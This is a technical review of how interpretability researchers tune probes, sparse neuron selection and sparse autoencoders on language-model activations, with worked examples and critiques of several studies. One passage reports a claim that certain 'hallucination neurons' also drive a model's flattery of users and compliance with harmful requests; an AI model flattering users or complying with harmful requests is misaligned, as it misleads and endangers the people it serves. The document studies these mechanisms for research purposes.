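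The researchers tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for probes than raw activations. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might need less data or generalise better. The baselines, all trained on raw activations, were L2 logistic regression, unpenalised logistic regression on the main principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each SAE probe, the researchers kept the k latents whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted an L1 logistic regression to them.

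Every method had ten candidate settings. For logistic regression these were values of C from 0.00001 to 100,000, a range wide enough to approach both limiting directions. The researchers chose the setting with the highest validation AUC, using a scheme that depended on the number of labelled examples:

| Examples | How they chose the setting |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | AUC on the training examples themselves |
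| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

With very few examples, these scores barely distinguish the candidates. Two held-out examples, one from each class, can only give an AUC of 0, ½ or 1. Many methods reached a perfect validation score at the smallest sizes, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

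They then chose among methods in the same way, an approach they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they took the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on a separate test set. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, so the difference in test AUC measures what a practitioner would gain from SAEs.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Extra options can lower performance because a slightly worse probe will sometimes score highest on validation by luck. Selection does not explain the whole result, though, since SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

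SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data, although validation chose them on up to 40 tasks. They did better with latents from every token of the prompt. On 60 tasks, such probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

Before these comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues tested which SAEs to use. Probes improved with a higher L0 (the average number of latents active per input) and a larger k, while dictionary size made little difference. They therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0 and set k to 16 or 128. They chose these settings by average test AUC, which they acknowledge leaks a little test data. The leak could only have helped the SAE probes, so it does not weaken the negative result. They tested SAEs as inputs to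 probes and do not present the result as a verdict on other uses of SAEs.

### When the validation labels are wrong

Kantamneni and colleagues did not use validation scores to choose between methods in two of their experiments. In the first, they kept the test labels clean but randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, which also corrupted the validation labels. They reasoned that a practitioner would use whichever method had worked best elsewhere, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe again showed no advantage.

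Random flips make validation less sensitive but do not reverse the ranking on average. If the classes are balanced and a share ρ of the labels is wrong, a probe with a true AUC of A has an expected validation AUC of

½ + (1 − 2ρ)(A − ½).

At ρ = 0.4, probes with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 have expected scores of 0.58 and 0.57. With about 200 validation examples, each score has a standard error of 0.04, so the choice between them is close to random. At ρ = 0.5, the scores contain no information.

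Real label errors are rarely so random. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected mistakes in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled for grammaticality. They used three language models to label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original on 25%. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE latent matched the majority most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. But this comparison favours probes that fit the original labels poorly, because matching the majority on a disputed sentence means contradicting the original label. Even a coin flip would match the majority half the time. Over all the sentences, the three probes were about equally accurate.

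### When new data come from elsewhere

The second experiment without validation-based choice tested covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. Kantamneni and colleagues altered the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating prompts into another language. The validation data still came from the original distribution, so choosing by validation score could select the wrong probe however many validation examples there were.

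One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent, which responds to mentions of living rooms, had a validation AUC of 1.00, while another, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had 0.73. On French prompts, their AUCs fell to 0.64 and 0.65. The first latent did not respond to the French phrase. Across the eight tasks, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

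Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. A language model had rewritten each question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, abbreviated clinical notes and casual speech. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style. AUC fell by an average of 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties and 0.10 on the other styles. On two other collections of exam questions, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21. Rewriting questions from the collection with the 0.21 drop in the style of the training questions made no difference, so their format does not explain the larger drop.

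The difference of means was more robust to style than a logistic probe with C = 1. It lost 0.075 on average, while the probe lost 0.095. On clinical notes, the most distant style, it did better than the probe in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The clinical-note comparison is less strict than the main one because it includes rewritten versions of training questions. The researchers also picked each model's layer by its score on the test questions, although many layers gave similar results.

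Mishra and colleagues describe the difference of means as unregularised and conclude that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe depend too much on the textbook style. The limits derived above suggest the opposite, because the logistic probe approaches the difference of means as its penalty grows. The penalty at C = 1 may have been too weak for 800 training examples. Scoring a range of C values on the clinical notes would test this explanation.

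Even with a strong penalty, the direction found may not generalise to other datasets. Lee and colleagues compared the difference of means for hallucinated answers across their three datasets and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Directions from two halves of a single dataset, split by question category, had a similarity of 0.85. In a pilot test, a direction from prewritten answers had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on answers that the model had generated itself. The best probe on the prewritten answers had reached 0.94. Cross-validation within any one of these datasets would not detect this failure.

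A better test is to leave out a whole dataset at a time. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) did this for probes that detect malicious prompts, trained on a mixture of 29 datasets. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation, but five probe designs had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 when the test dataset was left out of training. Researchers can choose λ the same way, by averaging the score at each λ over the left-out datasets. The average is still only a guide to new data that differ from the training data in the same sorts of ways as these datasets differ from each other.

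If the validation data contain known groups, another option is to choose λ by the probe's accuracy on its worst group. Suppose 95% of bird photographs show the bird against its usual background. One probe is right on 97% of these and 60% of the rest, while another is right on 93% and 85%. The first has the higher average accuracy, 95% against 93%, but the second has the higher worst-group accuracy. The method requires group labels, and small groups give noisy scores. With 50 photographs in the rare group, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. The method also does not protect against changes that the groups do not represent.

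Ordinary validation also tends to keep unreliable information. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, note that features whose relation to the label changes between settings can still improve prediction in the original setting. Removing them may therefore lower accuracy on the validation data even if it helps elsewhere. Their approach uses pairs of inputs that should have the same label, such as one bird against two backgrounds. If **d**ⱼ is the difference between the activations of pair j, a direct remedy is to add the penalty

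(λ/k) Σⱼ (**w**·**d**ⱼ)²

for k pairs. An L2 penalty treats all directions alike, while this one discourages the probe from using directions in which paired inputs differ. Bai and colleagues instead estimate the main directions of difference and delete them before fitting. On two image benchmarks, deletion improved average accuracy under shift for all eight training objectives they tried, and it beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researcher must still choose how many directions to delete, and validation data from the original setting can favour deleting too few.

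### High scores on arbitrary labels

A probe can predict well on held-out data without detecting the concept its labels represent. A simple check is to shuffle the labels and train again. Lee and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.500 with random labels, and Mishra and colleagues obtained 0.488 with shuffled ones. These results are evidence against leakage between the training and test data. But shuffling removes any relation between activations and labels, so even a probe that can memorise its training set should score at chance on new examples.

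Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, are more demanding. Each word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be in class 1 and "run" always in class 0. A probe can succeed on held-out text only by memorising which words belong to which class. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, most of its accuracy could come from recognising individual words.

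A stronger L2 penalty may not stop a probe from memorising word labels. Suppose each word has its own perpendicular direction in the activations, all words are equally common and produce activations of the same length, and half of the words are in each class. The difference of means then gives every class-1 word's direction the same positive weight and every class-0 word's direction the same negative weight. The offset is zero, so the probe classifies every word from the training set correctly however large λ is. If some words are much more common than others, a strongly penalised probe can misclassify rare words, but it still memorises the common ones. Real activations overlap and vary with context, so the effect of λ on selectivity needs to be measured. One way is to test the probe on words left out of training entirely, where memorised labels don't help.

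### Weights and activation patterns

Even when a probe detects the right concept, its largest weights can fall on neurons that carry no information about it. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in 2014. In the simplest case, neuron 1 contains a signal plus noise, and neuron 2 contains only the same noise. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best probe gives the two neurons equal and opposite weights.

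The penalty controls how much of this noise the probe cancels. Let neuron 1 differ by 2 between the classes and neuron 2 not differ at all. Both have the same shared noise of variance 4, and each also has its own noise of variance 0.25. With plentiful data and an averaged squared-error loss, the direction of a ridge probe is (Σ + λI)⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), where Σ is the covariance within each class. This gives:

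| λ | Weight on neuron 2, relative to neuron 1 | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −0.76 | 0.96 |
| 4 | −0.48 | 0.89 |
| 40 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| Towards infinity | 0 | 0.75 |

Held-out validation favours λ = 0, where neuron 2 appears almost as important as neuron 1. Only the weakest predictor in the table correctly shows that neuron 2 is uninformative. The difference of means does not cancel noise, which may partly explain why it fell well short of the penalised probe in the hallucination experiments.

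Haufe and colleagues propose keeping the accurate probe but interpreting its activation pattern instead of its weights. The pattern describes how the activations change when the concept is present, rather than how to extract the concept from them, which is what the weights describe. Each neuron's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the probe's output, divided by the variance of the output, so the pattern is proportional to Σ**w**. For the Fisher direction, **w** = Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), so Σ**w** is the difference of class means. In the example, the pattern is correctly zero for neuron 2 at λ = 0.

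Patterns can still be misleading, because they include everything that differs between the two sets of examples. One of the 113 datasets tested whether a probe could distinguish text by a language model from text by people. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The SAE latent that separated the classes well responded mainly to punctuation, and so did the logistic probe when they ran it on other text. The validation and test sets came from the same collection, so choosing λ by held-out score would not penalise this shortcut.

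Showing that the network uses the direction requires changing the activations and observing the output; weights and patterns are not enough. Lee and colleagues did this for one model on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Strengthening the hallucination direction made the model's answers less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful. They compared the effect with that of ten random directions. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's answers to such questions, but not that it affects other kinds of hallucination, for which the difference of means points in a different direction.

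## Sparse probes: choosing which neurons and how many

A dense probe can show that a layer encodes a concept but not which neurons encode it. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so a researcher must choose which neurons to include and how many. Held-out accuracy can rule out poor choices, but quite different sets of neurons often predict about equally well.

### Which neurons to include

The cheapest methods score each neuron separately and keep the k highest. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced k-sparse probing of language models in this form, tested three such scores:

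- the mean difference, which is the gap between a neuron's average values with and without the concept
- the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the two classes with the variation inside them
- the mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

These scores ignore overlap between neurons, so the top ten may carry the same information ten times.

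A fitted probe takes the overlap into account. The researcher fits a dense probe with an L1 or elastic-net penalty and ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The ranking then depends on how the penalty divides weight among similar neurons. Adaptive thresholding reduces this dependence by refitting in stages:

1. Fit an elastic-net probe to a large set of neurons.
2. Keep a smaller number of neurons, those with the largest absolute weights.
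3. Refit the probe to the neurons that remain, and repeat until only k are left.

Exact optimisation searches directly for the best subset of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which avoids fitting every subset. Each fit gives the training loss of one subset and a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. The algorithm then fits the subset with the lowest bound, updates the bounds, and stops when no untried subset could beat the best one so far. This guarantees the best subset only for training loss at one L2 strength, and a strong L2 penalty is often necessary for the search to finish in reasonable time. Gurnee and colleagues also limited the search to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and to one minute per problem, and it often ran out of time when k was larger.

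### A good probe can rank neurons badly

Suppose that a layer has eleven neurons, each normally distributed with variance one within each class. Ten of them are exact copies of one another, and their averages differ by 2 between the classes. The eleventh is independent of the rest, and its averages differ by only 1. With plentiful data and a very weak L2 penalty, a dense logistic probe divides a total weight of 2 equally among the copies, so each gets 0.2, while the eleventh neuron gets 1. The least informative neuron therefore ranks first, although the probe itself has the highest AUC that any probe could achieve, 0.94. If the researcher trains a new probe on the top neurons from each method, the results are:

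| Method | AUC with one neuron | AUC with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Weights of the dense L2 probe | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Exact search | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The mean difference picks the best single neuron first, but then adds a useless copy of it. Adaptive thresholding succeeds here if it goes from eleven neurons to five, then two, then one. With five neurons left, the eleventh neuron still has the largest weight, so going straight from five to one would wrongly keep it. Once only one copy is left, that copy has a weight of 2, which is larger than the eleventh neuron's, and it survives the last cut. None of the methods can show which of the ten copies matters to the network.

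Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised studies that judge a neuron ranking by the accuracy of a probe on its top neurons. This accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking, so a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good. A fair comparison uses the same kind of probe for every selection of neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did. It should also include randomly chosen neurons, because a probe can often do well with almost any neurons when the information is spread across many of them.

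### Results from the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no concepts in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and the occupation of a named person. Tuning every probe was impractical, so they chose settings such as penalty strengths on a small subset of concepts and models and used them for all the probes. Before applying most methods, they kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept.

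Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects). The table gives the average F1 on test data for the best layer, and the time per fit:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
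| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The F-statistic gave almost the same results as the mean difference. L1 weights were the worst non-random choice for a single neuron and the best for eight, as expected if fitted weights are a poor guide to individual neurons but help avoid redundant ones. But the differences are small, and the simplest score works nearly as well as a search that takes about 180 times as long. All the results, including those for random neurons, are slightly too high because the researchers picked the best layer in each case by its test score.

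The effect of k varied greatly between concepts. One neuron was enough to detect some languages almost perfectly, but sparse probes were poor at telling true factual statements from false ones. On that task, accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the large probe was detecting a pattern associated with unexpected endings rather than a dedicated representation of falsehood.

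Superposition is only one possible explanation for a large gain from extra neurons. A network might instead have separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and other athletes, in which case a probe for "athlete" needs all of them. It might also combine neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football" to represent a living female footballer. Checking which neurons are active together can identify the first arrangement, since only one sport's neuron should respond to each athlete, but it can't distinguish the second from superposition.

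Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave evidence for superposition beyond the number of neurons. For 21 compound words, they found many single neurons that distinguished the phrase from others sharing one of its words, although these neurons were polysemantic on a wider range of text. Individual neurons also predicted the compound words better than random directions in the same layer did, so the neurons were not an arbitrary set of axes. The first quarter of the layers had unusually large input weights and strongly negative offsets, as an idealised model of superposition predicts. They consider this last result only suggestive, because other mechanisms could produce it.

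The compound-word results also show how much k depends on the negative examples. One neuron can look sufficient when it only has to separate "social security" from a few similar phrases. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. Most of the other activations came from section headings, which are rare in a random sample of text.

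Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but not for every concept. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words changed little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that large models may also split a broad concept between several specialised neurons. For example, a larger model might replace a single neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations and for constants in code. The probe would then need a larger k, even though each neuron had become more specific.

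### What ablation adds

Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism was that a network may encode information without using it. Ablation tests whether a network uses a neuron by replacing the neuron's value with zero or its average and measuring the effect on the network's output. Gurnee and colleagues set one French-language neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model, which raised the model's loss on French text by 8% and barely changed its loss on other text. This is much stronger evidence that the neuron helps the model process French than the probe's accuracy is. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

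A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. Ablating individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or that other neurons carry the same information. A large effect may partly reflect general disruption, because replacing a neuron's value with zero or an average can create activations that never occur naturally. Ablating random neurons from the same layer helps to rule this out.

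Some studies instead ablate the probe's inputs and leave the network unchanged. This measures how much the probe depends on the neurons, which for a linear probe can be calculated from its weights and the activations. It provides no evidence about whether the network uses those neurons.

### Rules for how many

Choosing the k with the best validation score tends to select the largest k tested, because extra neurons rarely make a probe much worse when there is enough data. This rule would give k = 8 for every row of the Pythia table. The 113-dataset study found the same tendency with SAE latents. A researcher can instead choose the smallest k that scores within some tolerance of the best, but the chosen k then depends on the tolerance. For exact search, a tolerance of 0.02 gives k = 4 and 0.01 gives k = 6.

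Gurnee and colleagues usually report the whole curve instead of choosing a single k. For compound words, they found that the logistic loss on test data fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then levelled off. They suggest this break might indicate how many neurons the model uses. However, the task was easy, and harder negative examples might move the break.

Another approach is to fix the number of neurons in advance. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* does this to test whether a few neurons can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The study joins the activations of all layers into one vector and adjusts the strength of an L1 penalty until 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the weights are non-zero. It then fits an L2 probe to the selected neurons alone. For comparison, it trains L2 probes on random subsets of the same size and averages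 the results over 30 random seeds.

Even the smallest selection, about ten neurons, worked well on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. Random subsets also had some success, and the gap between selected and random neurons was widest for the smallest subsets. The study concludes that information about grammaticality is spread across most layers, but that some neurons carry a disproportionate share. The random baseline supports this conclusion but does not show that the selected neurons are unique. A stricter test would remove them and select another ten. If the second set did as well, the first would be one of several equivalent sets. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this removal to find redundant neurons.

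Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in Deep NLP Models*, choose the two strengths of an elastic-net penalty with a score that combines several accuracies:

S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_top − A_bottom) − β(A_free − A_pen).

A_pen is the accuracy of the penalised probe, and A_free is the accuracy of an unpenalised probe. A_top is the penalised probe's accuracy when only its highest-ranked neurons keep their values, and A_bottom is its accuracy when only its lowest-ranked neurons do. The first term raises the score of penalties that separate useful neurons from useless ones, and the second lowers the score of penalties that reduce accuracy.

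Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that the unpenalised probe has an accuracy of 0.95. Three penalties might give:

| Penalty | A_pen | A_top | A_bottom | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Choosing by validation accuracy alone would select the weak penalty, while choosing by S selects the medium one. But A_top and A_bottom come from ablating the probe's inputs without refitting the probe. If an L1 term has put all the weight on one of two near-identical neurons, the other appears useless. S is therefore higher for a concentrated ranking, even if the choice of neurons was arbitrary.

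### Choosing C by overlap

A fourth rule is to repeat the selection on different samples and choose the penalty that gives the most consistent neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used this rule to find neurons that distinguish human writing from text by six language models. They did not train BERT for the task. For each text, they recorded the activation of BERT's summary token in each of 12 layers, which gave 12 × 768 = 9,216 values that they call neurons. Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word for values immediately after a layer's non-linear function, because elsewhere a network could mix the axes without changing what it computes. There is then less reason to expect a concept to line up with a few axes.

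Blicharz and Grunwald measured consistency by the Jaccard overlap of two sets of neurons A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 80 neurons that share 66 have an overlap of 66/94 ≈ 0.70. Two random sets of 80 out of 9,216 would have an overlap of about 0.004.

They tested six values of C from 0.001 to 0.05 and six sample sizes from 500 to 7,500 texts. For every combination and every generator, they drew 15 samples, fitted an L1 logistic probe to each, and averaged the overlap over all pairs of selections. They then looked for the combination whose lowest overlap across the six generators was highest, as long as each fit selected at least 50 neurons on average. With 7,500 texts, their grid gives:

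| C | Average neurons selected, by generator | Lowest overlap among the six generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13–22 | 0.81 |
| 0.002 | 33–44 | 0.76 |
| 0.005 | 78–103 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 120–183 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 179–327 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 283–642 | 0.44 |

Blicharz and Grunwald chose C = 0.005. For GPT-2, the generator with the lowest overlap at this setting, two selections of about 103 neurons typically shared about 83. Overlap falls steadily as C grows, so the requirement to select at least 50 neurons determined the choice of C. A minimum of 30 would have led to C = 0.002, and a minimum of 100 to C = 0.01. They set the minimum to have enough neurons for their later experiments, so it isn't evidence of how many neurons carry the signal. Without a minimum, the rule would have favoured penalties so strong that they selected no neurons. In the smallest samples, even C = 0.005 selected no neurons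 for any generator, and these empty selections received a perfect overlap of 1.

The choice of 7,500 texts has a similar weakness. At C = 0.005, the overlap for GPT-2 rose from 0.29 with 1,000 texts to 0.68 with 7,500. More data do make a selection more reliable, but larger samples also share more of their texts, because all were drawn from a pool of only about 10,000. Two random samples of 1,000 share about 10% of their texts, and two of 7,500 share 75%. If every sample contained all 10,000 texts, the overlap would be 1 however arbitrary the selection. A fixed C is also a weaker penalty in a larger sample, and the average number of neurons selected for GPT-2 rose from 3 to 103.

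With the settings fixed, Blicharz and Grunwald ran five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds and called a neuron stable if at least 12 of the 15 fits selected it. This left 45 to 62 neurons per generator. A new L2 probe on these neurons alone had an accuracy of 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216. The small probe's figures are probably a little too high, because each test fold had been training data in most of the fits that selected the neurons.

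The selections were much less consistent across generators. The stable sets of different generators had an average overlap of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.24, both far above chance but well below the 0.67 to 0.76 between fits for a single generator. Three pairs of generators shared no stable neurons. High overlap under resampling therefore shows that the procedure gives repeatable results for one collection of texts, but not that the neurons detect AI-written text in general.

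Testing on unseen generators gives better evidence of generality. Blicharz and Grunwald grouped 11 generators into five families and selected neurons with each family left out in turn, using a stronger penalty (C = 0.001) for the larger training set. Probes on the 91 to 125 stable neurons had an accuracy of 76% to 94% on the unseen family. Probes on all the neurons were more accurate every time, at 89% to 99.7%, so they are the better choice for a detector that needs the highest accuracy.

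Blicharz and Grunwald also tried a second selection rule, which kept every neuron whose own AUC was above 0.7 or below 0.3 and whose difference between classes was statistically significant. This gave largely different neurons from the L1 selection, with an overlap between 0.05 and 0.19. Many neurons that are informative on their own add little to a probe that already contains similar ones, so the L1 fit leaves them out.

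Blicharz and Grunwald also replaced the selected neurons' activations in a human text with those from an AI-written text on a similar subject. This changed the probe's verdict for 1% to 8% of texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times the rate for random neurons. Setting the selected neurons to their averages reduced accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by about 1 point for the sixth. They call the swaps causal evidence, but the swaps changed the stored activations given to the probe, not BERT's own computation. The experiments show that the L2 probe relies on the selected neurons more than on random ones, but that many other neurons can substitute for them.

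### The dispute over hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) claimed in *H-Neurons* that a very small share of a language model's neurons predicts hallucination. They also reported that changing these neurons' values alters the model's behaviour, and that the neurons arise during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. In their account, the same neurons contribute to flattery of the user and compliance with harmful requests.

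In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They asked each model questions from three datasets ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time or never. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the size of its layer's whole output, then fitted an L1 logistic probe with C = 1 to all 348,160 neurons.

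The probes for Gemma kept between 4 and 10 neurons. In the main runs, their AUC on new questions was 0.81 for TriviaQA (general knowledge), 0.97 for BioASQ (biomedicine) and 0.63 for NQ-Open (web searches). Cavus and colleagues therefore accept that a few neurons can predict hallucination. They doubt that these particular neurons are special, and used three checks to find out:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Highly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled fits | Also near the top of an L2 ranking |
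|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

"Highly correlated" means a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. The L2 ranking counts only as many top neurons as the L1 probe selected. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the probe left out. The lasso typically leaves out such substitutes when variables are correlated.

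The table is good evidence against a unique set of neurons, though each check has limits. Among 348,160 neurons, most may have a highly correlated partner, so the figure of 19 needs to be compared with the figure for randomly chosen neurons. L1 and L2 are likely to rank correlated neurons differently even when both probes use the same information. The overlaps come from only five resamples, and they are coarse for very small sets because two selections of four neurons that share three have an overlap of 0.6. They are not comparable with the overlaps in the BERT study, which resampled the data differently. Cavus and colleagues kept C at 1 throughout, so a different value might have given a more consistent selection.

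Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons affect the models' answers. Setting nine of them to zero reduced Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the same intervention on MedGemma reduced its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, which they regard as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with suppression of other neurons. In the TriviaQA experiment, suppressing random neurons from the same layers reduced accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with hallucination. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the original claim, because suppressing neurons that promote hallucination should make the answers more accurate.

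Results across datasets suggest that many neurons carry the same information. Four neurons in Gemma were selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, far more than expected by chance, but none of them was also selected for NQ-Open. Even so, a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUC of 0.87 on BioASQ. Every other transfer between datasets was also better than chance, including both directions between BioASQ and NQ-Open, which had no selected neurons in common.

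A few months earlier, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a method that addresses some of these problems in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They studied invented academic references and searched for neurons separately for each part of a reference, such as the authors or the year. They searched Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 1.77 million neurons of the relevant type, and replaced the single L1 fit with an elastic net and stability selection. With 20 half-size samples and a 60% threshold, for example, a neuron would have to be selected in at least 12 of the fits.

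The two changes work well together because an elastic net tends to select near-identical neurons together, which makes them less likely to split their selections and miss the threshold. However, the resulting list is longer and can include neurons with no role of their own. The bound on false selections offers little protection here. With 1.77 million neurons and a 60% threshold, it would allow each fit to select nearly 600 neurons for one expected false selection, and it assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is unrealistic when neurons are correlated.

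Chen and colleagues report that suppressing their neurons made references more accurate and amplifying them increased errors, while ablating random neurons brought no such improvement. These effects are in the direction the name "hallucination neuron" implies, unlike those in Gemma and MedGemma. They also found that dense probes trained on one part of a reference had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but performed near chance on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59. They conclude that the model represents each type of error separately. That may be right, but a probe could also fail on other parts simply because names and years produce very different activations, whether or not they are correct.

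## Sparse autoencoders: why held-out reconstruction error names no best sparsity

Unlike a probe, which has to predict labels it does not receive as input, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only has to reproduce its input, even when the activation is held out. Held-out error therefore keeps falling as the sparsity penalty weakens. If a researcher instead fixes how many latents may be active, held-out error can be lower for a dictionary that mixes features than for the correct one.

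### Why the error curve has no minimum

The SAE objective has two parts, both averaged over activations: the squared reconstruction error E, and λ times the sum of the latents' values, S. Compare the best SAE at a weak penalty λ₁ with the best one at a stronger penalty λ₂. Each has the lowest objective at its own penalty, so

E₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁S₂ and E₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂S₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ is no larger than S₁. The first inequality then gives E₁ ≤ E₂. If training finds the best SAE for each λ, the training error never falls as λ grows.

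The same is true of a probe, whose held-out error has a minimum only because there are few examples for each weight. SAEs have far more data. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on 5 to 50 million activations. For their smallest model, with 512 neurons per layer and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, that is between 5,000 and 50,000 activation values for every weight. With so much data, the average error on new activations is almost the same as on the training set. Rare latents can still overfit, since one that is active once in a million tokens has at most 50 examples, but they contribute little to the total error.

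Held-out error would be a poor guide to the best sparsity even if data were scarce, because the useless dictionary described earlier, which only copies the positive and negative parts of each neuron, has a held-out error of exactly zero.

Noise in the activations does not give reconstruction error a minimum at an intermediate sparsity, because the SAE's target contains the same noise as its input. In the earlier example with ten real effects among 1,000 variables, prediction risk compared the soft-thresholded values with the noise-free truth and was lowest at a threshold of 1.95. Comparing them with the noisy values zⱼ instead gives an error of zⱼ² for each value below the threshold t and t² for each value above it. The total is lowest at t = 0, where nothing is removed.

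*Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) describes this as a general difficulty, since there is no separate outcome to predict from the held-out inputs. One remedy is to divide the variables as well as the examples, and to predict one group of variables from the other. Suppose an activation consists of ten independent noise values with variance one. Reconstructing it from k perpendicular directions has an expected held-out error of 10 − k, which falls with every direction added. If some values are hidden, the others don't help predict them, so the best prediction uses no directions. An SAE's dictionary would score well on this test for capturing which features occur together, which is different from separating them.

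### The missing knee

Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 (the average number of active latents) and look for a compromise. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) calls its validation-loss curves a Pareto front, meaning the settings where neither sparsity nor error can improve without worsening the other. Such curves can show that one type of SAE reconstructs better than another at the same L0, but they give no basis for choosing a point along the curve.

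Cunningham and colleagues varied λ to look for a sharp bend, or knee, in the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but found a smooth curve every time. A knee might have been a natural place to stop adding latents, because each one up to that point would capture a real feature and later ones would add little. The researchers took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

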